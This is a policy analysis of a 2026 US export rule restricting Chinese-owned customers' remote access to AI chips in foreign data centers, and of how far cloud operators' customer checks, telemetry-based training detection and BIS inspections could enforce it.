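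An operator without a license by that date will "face future export restrictions". BIS probably chose deliberately not to say that the operator would be breaking the law. If a data center received its chips lawfully and has served the same tenant since, nobody has exported, reexported or transferred anything that BIS could license. BIS can still deny that operator more American chips. This is a serious threat to Aolani, which presumably wants to keep growing, but a weaker one to an operator that doesn't want more chips.

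The deadline is also tight because operators must obtain the license in that time, not just apply for it. BIS's regulations give the government up to 90 days to resolve an application, and that period pauses in some situations, such as while BIS waits for an answer from the applicant. An operator that applied on the first day could therefore miss the deadline without doing anything wrong.

Applying has its own risk, because an operator has to tell BIS what it has been doing. The rule's assertions about past deployments add to that risk, though Morrison Foerster considers them contestable. The headquarters test is the most likely basis for treating an old deployment as illegal. If the test covers chips that an operator ordered for a tenant already under contract, Aivres's sale to Indosat may have needed a license in 2025.

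That reading would be surprising, because the lawyers who spoke to the Journal about INF thought the deal was legal, and BIS would have had little need to publish new restrictions if the old ones already covered tenants. BIS could answer that the new section also covers tenants who arrive after the sale, which the old test did not. BIS can generally seek civil penalties for five years after a violation, so an operator's lawyer may reasonably want to know the agency's view of last year's lease before applying for permission to continue it.

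### Data centers inside the United States

The license requirement applies to data centers "wherever located", but the license is for an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer. None of these happens when a supplier delivers a chip within the United States, so the requirement covers foreign data centers but not American ones. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) incorrectly describes it as covering any data center, anywhere.

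Shipping the chip from a factory in Taiwan to Virginia doesn't change the result, because that shipment is an import, not a reexport. A change of tenant in Virginia isn't an in-country transfer, because that term applies only within a foreign country. BIS wrote that the rule is about computing power in "foreign data centers", and its summary refers to overseas ones.

US sites might still count in one situation. If an operator links a site in Virginia to one in Johor so that they work as a single system, a Chinese tenant's chips at both could count toward the 12 million TPP. The operator would then need a license for the chips it ships to Johor, but not for those in Virginia.

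A Chinese company that cannot rent 1,000 H100s in Singapore under the new rule can therefore still try to rent them in the United States. The EAR would treat Tencent's reported deal with Oracle very differently depending on whether the chips were in Malaysia or Texas.

Johnson makes a different mistake, describing the restrictions as applying to data centers in arms-embargoed countries (the D:5 list). The list applies to the headquarters of the customer or its parent, so a data center in Tokyo or Frankfurt needs a license if its large customer belongs to a company in Beijing.

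### Licenses for five countries

Under the second main part of the rule, BIS now requires a license to send accelerators to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, regardless of who the tenant is. BIS imposed this requirement because it sees "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. Most of the reported leases and much of the suspected smuggling were in Southeast Asia, so the four Asian countries were an obvious choice. Brazil is more surprising, because none of the best-known leases is there.

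The 12 million TPP threshold does not apply to this requirement. A Malaysian university that wants one server with eight H100s is below the limit for remote access, but its supplier still needs a license unless an exception applies. BIS can therefore review small data centers before they receive any chips. It could also attach license conditions about tenants, including those that rent far fewer than 757 H100s. It cannot do this in Japan or Australia, where an operator without a Chinese parent or large Chinese tenant still needs no license.

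Companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports the shipments, which Stan says happens monthly. The exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage in Johor, because they can install new chips while a local competitor waits for a license. But the exemption covers only the country requirement, so Oracle could bring accelerators into Malaysia for an American customer without a license but would need one for a large cluster it planned to rent to ByteDance.

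The US government also threatened governments that "tolerate evasion" of the rule. It could restrict imports from their countries, impose further license requirements, lower their status in the export control system, and add the companies involved to the Entity List. Import restrictions are an unusual threat in an export rule, and would hurt a country like Malaysia far more than losing some data center business.

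### What replaced the AI Diffusion Rule

In the same document, BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, 18 months after announcing that it would not enforce the rule. The rescission removed the worldwide license requirement, several license exceptions and the control on model weights. BIS restored the earlier license requirements for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept two parts of the rescinded rule, an exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing.

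Under the new rule, operators in Southeast Asia again need permission to buy accelerators, as they did under the Diffusion Rule. The Diffusion Rule also required them to recognize very large training runs, whereas § 744.24 requires them to know who owns a customer and how many chips that customer can use. They have to look at what the customer computes only if the customer relies on the exemption for recommender systems.

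The rule also limits how foreign chip factories and packagers can overcome the presumption that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is a restricted accelerator.

### Who wrote the rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in a press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

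Other reporting makes the division of work less clear. Shortly before the release, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* cited two people familiar with the process who said Commerce was finishing the rule. Commerce had shelved several related drafts earlier in the year. BIS staff may have supplied much of the technical material even if officials elsewhere made the decisions.

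The statement came during a public dispute over Megaspeed. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said Commerce was late in restricting Nvidia's exports to the company. President Trump acknowledged the tension, said "I understand both sides of it," and suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China.

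The rule has the same legal force whoever wrote it, because BIS issued it under its own authority. Who wrote it may still affect how the rule works in practice, because BIS will have to decide license applications, answer questions about the threshold and consider comments on a rule it has publicly attributed to two other bodies.

### Reactions from industry and China

Chip sellers reportedly went further than the rule required, refusing to supply cloud companies that had any Chinese tenants. Operators may still rent up to 12 million TPP to a Chinese-owned company without a license under § 744.24, and may apply for a license to rent more. The sellers' caution is understandable because they risk a penalty if they misjudge a tenant and can easily find another buyer if they turn an operator away.

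Morrison Foerster told its clients that the industry had expected only some of the changes, and that the others would have major implications. It singled out the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites as subjects for comments. It also suggested that operators with several sites consider separating the compute they supply to Chinese-owned customers from the rest. This could make compliance easier to prove, but could also help an operator keep each site just under the limit.

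China objected on 17 November, the day after the release. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the restrictions "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). "Long-arm jurisdiction" is China's usual term for American law that applies to business between other countries. The term describes the rule fairly accurately, since BIS now requires a license for some dealings between, for example, a Malaysian operator and a Chinese tenant. The US government responds that the operator accepted American conditions when it chose American chips, but the conditions were different for operators that bought their chips before November.

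China's commerce ministry threatened unspecified countermeasures if the United States were to "insist on going its own way" (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). It also asked Washington to return to consultation and said the rule departed from what the two countries' leaders had agreed. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* that the warning came days before Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping. Both governments therefore had a reason to leave room for a deal. The United States could use the rule in bargaining, because BIS could approve more licenses, raise the threshold or extend the February deadline without asking Congress.

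## How far customer checks could close the route

The November rule will work only if cloud operators and their suppliers know who a customer is, who ultimately owns it, how much computing power it can use and, if the customer relies on the recommender exemption, what it runs. An operator can work out the computing power from its billing records, but a determined customer can hide its owner for a long time.

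### What operators already record

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) examined what cloud companies can learn about a customer without reading its code or data. They used the companies' privacy policies and six interviews with large and small providers.

| Information | Do providers collect it? | Can a customer falsify or disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Much of it |
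| Type and number of chips rented, and for how long | Yes | Hardly or not at all |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some do | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Code and data | No | Does not arise |

The operator records how many chips a customer uses and for how long, because it needs those figures for billing, but names and addresses come from the customer. Its records are therefore less reliable about identity than about quantity, even though whether § 744.24 applies at all depends on the customer's identity.

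Network traffic gives operators partial evidence of what a tenant is doing. Operators meter the data that enters and leaves a cluster, and the traffic inside the cluster shows which machines are working on the same job. If several hundred gigabytes leave at the end of a lease, an operator might guess that the tenant has copied out a large model. The operator usually can't confirm this, because encrypted weights look like any other encrypted file.

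### How much a customer uses

The limit of 12 million TPP applies to the computing power a customer can use at one time. An operator that leases out 800 H100s, each with a TPP of 15,832, can calculate that the lease totals 12.7 million TPP and is over the limit. It doesn't need to know how efficiently the tenant uses the chips, as it would for a limit on total operations, such as the 10²⁶ in Biden's executive order.

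Counting the chips a customer rents is harder when the customer pays by the hour and may have 20 servers in the morning and 120 in the afternoon. Cloud companies can handle this with quotas, which many already set to stop one account from taking too many machines. Resellers are a bigger problem, because the cloud company knows how many chips a reseller has rented but not how the reseller has divided them among its own customers.

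### Who owns the customer

Heim and colleagues think identity checks are feasible for customers that want enough compute to train a frontier model, because there are few such customers. They suggest borrowing "enhanced due diligence" from finance, where a bank may commission an intelligence report on a risky customer or its beneficial owners.

Operators can afford a $50,000 investigation for the rentals that § 744.24 covers. At $2 per chip per hour, even 757 H100s, the most that fit under the limit, bring in about $13 million a year, and the investigation would cost 0.4 percent of that. The 2024 proposal would have required American providers to check every foreign customer, including those who spent a few dollars a month.

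The rule has been in force for only a few weeks, so it is too early to know how often such checks will fail. Any count of failures will also miss owners whose deception is never discovered. Egan and Heim's history of bank reporting rules suggests that a duty to check achieves little without enforcement.

The known rentals show how a customer check might fail. Tan warns that shell companies can hide who owns a customer, and that virtual private networks, which route a user's traffic through another location, can hide where the customer's engineers are. The developer behind the hard-drive trip to Malaysia had local directors and an offshore parent, and public records did not show who owned the parent. An operator that asked for papers on the whole ownership chain might not have found out either.

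How the operator treats customers whose parent company it cannot identify matters more than how well it investigates. If it accepts customers unless it finds a Chinese parent, a good shell company is enough to pass the check. Refusing customers that cannot prove who their parent is can work even when the operator never finds out. BIS already treats a customer's refusal to disclose where its parent is headquartered as a warning sign. A strict policy would also turn away some honest companies with secretive investors, which would have to give up some privacy or rent fewer chips.

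A cloud operator may not want to know what checks would reveal about a customer. Heim and colleagues warn that a cloud company with close ties to an AI developer has an unusually strong incentive to collude in false reporting. Their concern is partnerships like the one between Microsoft and OpenAI, but the warning also fits a small operator with one dominant tenant, such as Aolani, which would lose most of its business if it dropped ByteDance. Heim and colleagues suggest spot checks, protection for whistleblowers and perhaps licenses for cloud companies.

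### What the customer runs

Large training runs are the easiest kind of work to recognize. They keep thousands of accelerators at or near full power for days to months, according to the review *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026). Demand for inference, by contrast, rises and falls with users' daily and weekly routines. During training, the machines also exchange a lot of data with each other in regular patterns, but little with the outside world.

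Researchers have begun to measure how well software can distinguish AI training from other work. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use. They recorded 1,404 runs of training, inference and other work on nine chip models and trained a program to classify them. The program was right 98.2 percent of the time overall, but only 43 to 87 percent on the hardest jobs, including some the researchers had disguised. Their largest machines had eight chips, so the results may not carry over exactly to a cluster of thousands.

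Even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier mistook about 3 percent of non-training work for training. Suppose an operator has 1,000 customers that are not training models and ten that are. The classifier would wrongly flag about 30 customers and correctly flag nearly all of the ten, so about three out of four alarms would be false. An operator can avoid most of these false alarms by checking only customers that use large numbers of chips. Heim and colleagues recommend such a filter, and they warn that even a 5 percent error rate could be too high if each alarm goes to a regulator.

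These readings can help an honest operator check a tenant, but a regulator that distrusts the operator cannot rely on them, because the operator controls the machines that report them. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) points out that current chips provide little telemetry that an outsider can trust.

Electricity readings are harder to falsify. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) reports 1,610 traces recorded by a current probe on the power supply of a single GPU, including 680 from jobs meant to deceive. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulates a meter on the supply of a whole facility. Training alternates between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, which gives the power draw a rhythm. The simulated meter detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training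 runs, with a false alarm rate of 1 percent.

Kimpson and colleagues also simulated operators that tried to hide the rhythm. Over a day of measurement, the meter detected at least 87 percent of runs that used the most effective disguise. In small-scale tests, an operator using that disguise needed roughly two to four times as much compute to train an equally good model. But the power data came from a mathematical model, not a real data center, and other machinery with a similar rhythm can set off the detector. BIS would also need the consent of the operator or the host government to install a meter in Johor.

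None of this shows whether a customer qualifies for the recommender exemption, because recommender systems also involve training and inference. To check, an operator would still have to look at the customer's software.

Confidential computing might eventually get around this. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how a customer could use it to prove particular facts about a job, such as that it ran only an approved recommender program, while keeping the rest secret. But in 2024 Heim and colleagues wrote that nobody had fully validated such methods in commercial use. For now, most operators will have to rely on a customer's declaration and check whether the size and pattern of the work are plausible.

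Small computing jobs are the hardest to notice, but they can still matter. *Three Issues Undermining Compute-Based AI Policies*, from the research group Epoch AI, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the later o1. o1 was much better at difficult science and mathematics questions after extra training in reasoning, which probably took less than a tenth of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o. Developers have since used far more compute for reasoning training, so that fraction is out of date, but a short training run on an existing model can still improve it more than the run's size suggests.

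### Customers with several operators

An operator sees only its own machines. If a Chinese-owned company rents 750 H100s from one operator in Johor and another 750 from an unrelated operator in Bangkok, each lease is below the limit. Neither operator has to know about the other lease, and the customer does not have to disguise anything.

Researchers disagree about how easy it would be to detect a customer that split one training run across several clouds to avoid a limit. Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance Is Likely Feasible*, are fairly optimistic. But Rahman and Tajdari note that this conclusion depends on each cloud company reliably recognizing training on its own machines, and their own results on disguised jobs were uneven. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) calls detection challenging unless cloud companies share information. *Mechanisms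 to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that a regulator facing a determined opponent should assume that many apparently separate customers of one cloud could be a single actor.

Splitting a training run across locations is still much less efficient than training in one place. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites start-ups that have pretrained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents, while DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion. According to the same review, large training runs could become hard to detect within a decade if these methods keep improving.

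Running finished models is different because each cluster can answer its own users. A company would need about 120 leases just below the limit to match the 36,000 Blackwells in ByteDance's planned cluster. That is a lot of contracts to negotiate and keep secret, but a company that needed only a tenth as many chips could manage with 12.

Somebody would have to collect customer lists from many operators to find such totals. Nvidia may now be closest to having those lists, since it reportedly asks cloud companies for their customers' names before allocating chips. BIS learns about customers mainly when an operator applies for a license, and tenants don't trigger a license requirement for operators below the limit. In the five countries with the new license requirement, BIS could make tenant lists a condition of each license, though American companies and their subsidiaries generally don't need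 one.

### BIS's staff and inspections

The Government Accountability Office's *Export Controls* (2025) reports that BIS had 585 funded positions at the end of the 2024 fiscal year, 52 of them vacant, and had not made a long-term workforce plan since 2016. TTNews' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a reprint of a Bloomberg story from April 2026, reports that BIS had lost 101 employees, or 19 percent, since 2024. Congress gave the agency 23 percent more money for 2026, mostly for new enforcement positions, so inspections may recover sooner than licensing.

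Few BIS staff work abroad. BIS lists eleven positions for export control officers, who visit foreign buyers, including one in Singapore. Brazil is one of the five countries with a new license requirement, but in September 2024 BIS had no officer in South America and sometimes flew agents in, its enforcement chief said at the time (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). For fiscal year 2026, BIS asked Congress for money to hire 18 more officers and almost 200 special agents, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies, GAO Says* (2025).

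BIS has struggled to complete even the inspections it planned. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) covers checks on goods already shipped to China and Hong Kong. In fiscal year 2024, BIS selected 174 of 1.79 million shipments for checks, or about one in 10,000. Of the 642 checks it approved over five years, 99 were still open when the auditors looked, including 23 that nobody had carried out. In 13 cases with an unsatisfactory result, staff had not added the Chinese companies to an internal watch list. BIS managers learned of the overdue and missing checks from the auditors.

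Supervising rentals is easier than those figures suggest. Most of the 1.79 million exports were not accelerators, and large clusters are few and hard to move. BIS carried out 1,509 end-use checks worldwide in 2023. Visiting each of Malaysia's 117 approved data center projects once a year would equal about 8 percent of that total.

The visits would have to be more demanding, though. An officer can count servers in a day, but checking tenants means reading their contracts, tracing their owners and comparing both with the operator's usage records. BIS has not always done simpler follow-up well. In a separate audit of checks related to Russia and Belarus, the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General found weaknesses in how BIS chose shipments, recorded results and pursued possible violators.

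Licensing is also slow. In a July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren, a critic of BIS's leadership, wrote that applications took an average of 62 days in 2025, up from 38 in 2023. According to chip industry figures in the Bloomberg story, applications to export to allies such as Japan took an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025. At the 76-day pace, an operator that applied on the first day to keep a Chinese tenant would have received an answer two weeks before the February deadline. Applications involving ByteDance or Tencent will probably take longer than a routine sale to Japan.

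Operators may also get little help with the rule's unclear points, such as how to count several customers together. A week before BIS released the rule, *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) described the Commerce Department as emphasizing enforcement and engaging less with industry.

### Chinese chips and finished models

If checks succeed, customers will look for substitutes, most obviously Chinese accelerators, which Beijing already presses its technology companies to use. Tan thinks cloud controls could speed up China's effort to make all its own chips. But the lost computing power would be hard to replace quickly. King's low estimate is that China rents the equivalent of 670,000 H100s. Replacing them would take more than eight data centers the size of Huawei's at Horinger, which has the equivalent of about 81,000.

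The Chinese military's purchases also suggest that domestic chips are not yet good or plentiful enough. A June brief from the Washington think tank FDD (2026) summarizes a New York Times report on military procurement documents. The military kept buying Nvidia chips even as it ran more Huawei processors, and it planned to use the Nvidia chips for units that work on nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and war games. Customer checks on cloud tenants would not find these units, because they were trying to buy the chips.

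Data centers elsewhere in Asia could switch to Chinese chips too, though China has few to export now. Tan worries that, in the longer term, countries that stop buying American chips might also turn away from American technical standards and rules for handling data. An operator that no longer wanted Nvidia's next generation of chips would have much less reason to follow BIS's rules.

Companies that want to use AI and don't need to build it have a more immediate substitute in finished models. It is unclear whether § 744.24 treats someone who uses a model through an application as having access to computing power. The answer may rarely matter, because a customer would have to request about 86 billion tokens a day to keep a cluster at the limit busy. This figure follows from the assumptions used earlier, under which such a cluster can produce about a million tokens a second from a model like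 DeepSeek-V3.

Running a model for customers gives the supplier more control than renting out chips does. The supplier can refuse individual requests and, if it keeps records, can see what customers ask. Customers receive the model's answers but never its weights.

Anyone can download an open model's weights and run them on any suitable chip. Starting from one also greatly reduces the compute a developer needs. The fine-tuning job described earlier, ten billion tokens on DeepSeek-V3, takes about 1/1,500 of the operations in that model's final training run. A developer can therefore do a lot of useful work on a cluster far below the limit.

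### What an operator can take back

Egan and Heim saw renting chips as better than selling them in one respect: an operator can end a rental at any time. Heim and colleagues rate ending a rental as highly feasible, and providers routinely close accounts. Providers can also take milder steps, such as pausing one job or reducing the number of chips a customer can use while they ask questions.

| | Customer buys chips | Customer rents chips | Customer uses a finished model |
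|---|---|---|---|
| What the supplier can observe afterward | Little without an inspection | Chips, hours, power and traffic | Requests and answers, if it keeps them |
| Can the supplier stop the use? | No | Yes | Yes |
| What the customer keeps if the supplier stops | The chips and everything made on them | Trained weights and other results | Answers already received |

A supervised rental may be safer than a sale of the same chips because the operator can cut off a tenant who misuses them. BIS could do little to recover H200s from Beijing if ByteDance misused them. BIS could therefore approve some licenses for Chinese-owned tenants on condition that the operator reports their usage and can end their access.

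The advantage depends on speed, because a tenant keeps the models it has already copied out. At 40 percent utilization, ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia would perform about 3.1 × 10²⁴ operations a day, nearly as many as DeepSeek-V3's final training run used in total. If BIS took 62 days to decide that the lease should end, ByteDance could perform another 1.9 × 10²⁶ operations.

How far customer checks could close the route also depends on who operates the cloud. An American company would normally obey an order from the US government, but BIS can only threaten a Malaysian one with penalties or the loss of future chips. An operator that borrowed heavily to buy servers for one tenant may decide it cannot afford to comply.

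If customer checks push a Chinese developer off rented chips and onto Huawei's, American suppliers can no longer meter its work or threaten to stop it. That loss is acceptable if the developer ends up with much less compute, as it would now, but it will be harder to justify once Chinese chips are plentiful.

### What to expect from checks

Checks can work well on very large leases, which matter most for training frontier models. A company that wants 36,000 Blackwell chips in one place has to negotiate for months, fill much of a building and commit billions of dollars. An operator that doesn't know who is behind such a customer has probably avoided finding out. BIS has enough staff to look closely at a few dozen leases of this size, if it makes them a priority.

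Checks will be less effective against customers that need a thousand or two chips and have time to set up companies in several countries. Some will pass the checks, and others will legally stay below the limit by using several operators. The checks will still slow these customers down and raise their costs, and will keep most of them from assembling a large cluster. They are least useful against a customer that only wants to run finished models, since it can spread the work across many operators with little loss.

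Customer checks can't recover a model once a customer has copied its weights, or show who uses the model next. They also can't find chips that a buyer has smuggled into China. When a Chinese-owned company rents chips in Virginia, US export rules still don't generally require the cloud operator to ask who owns the company.
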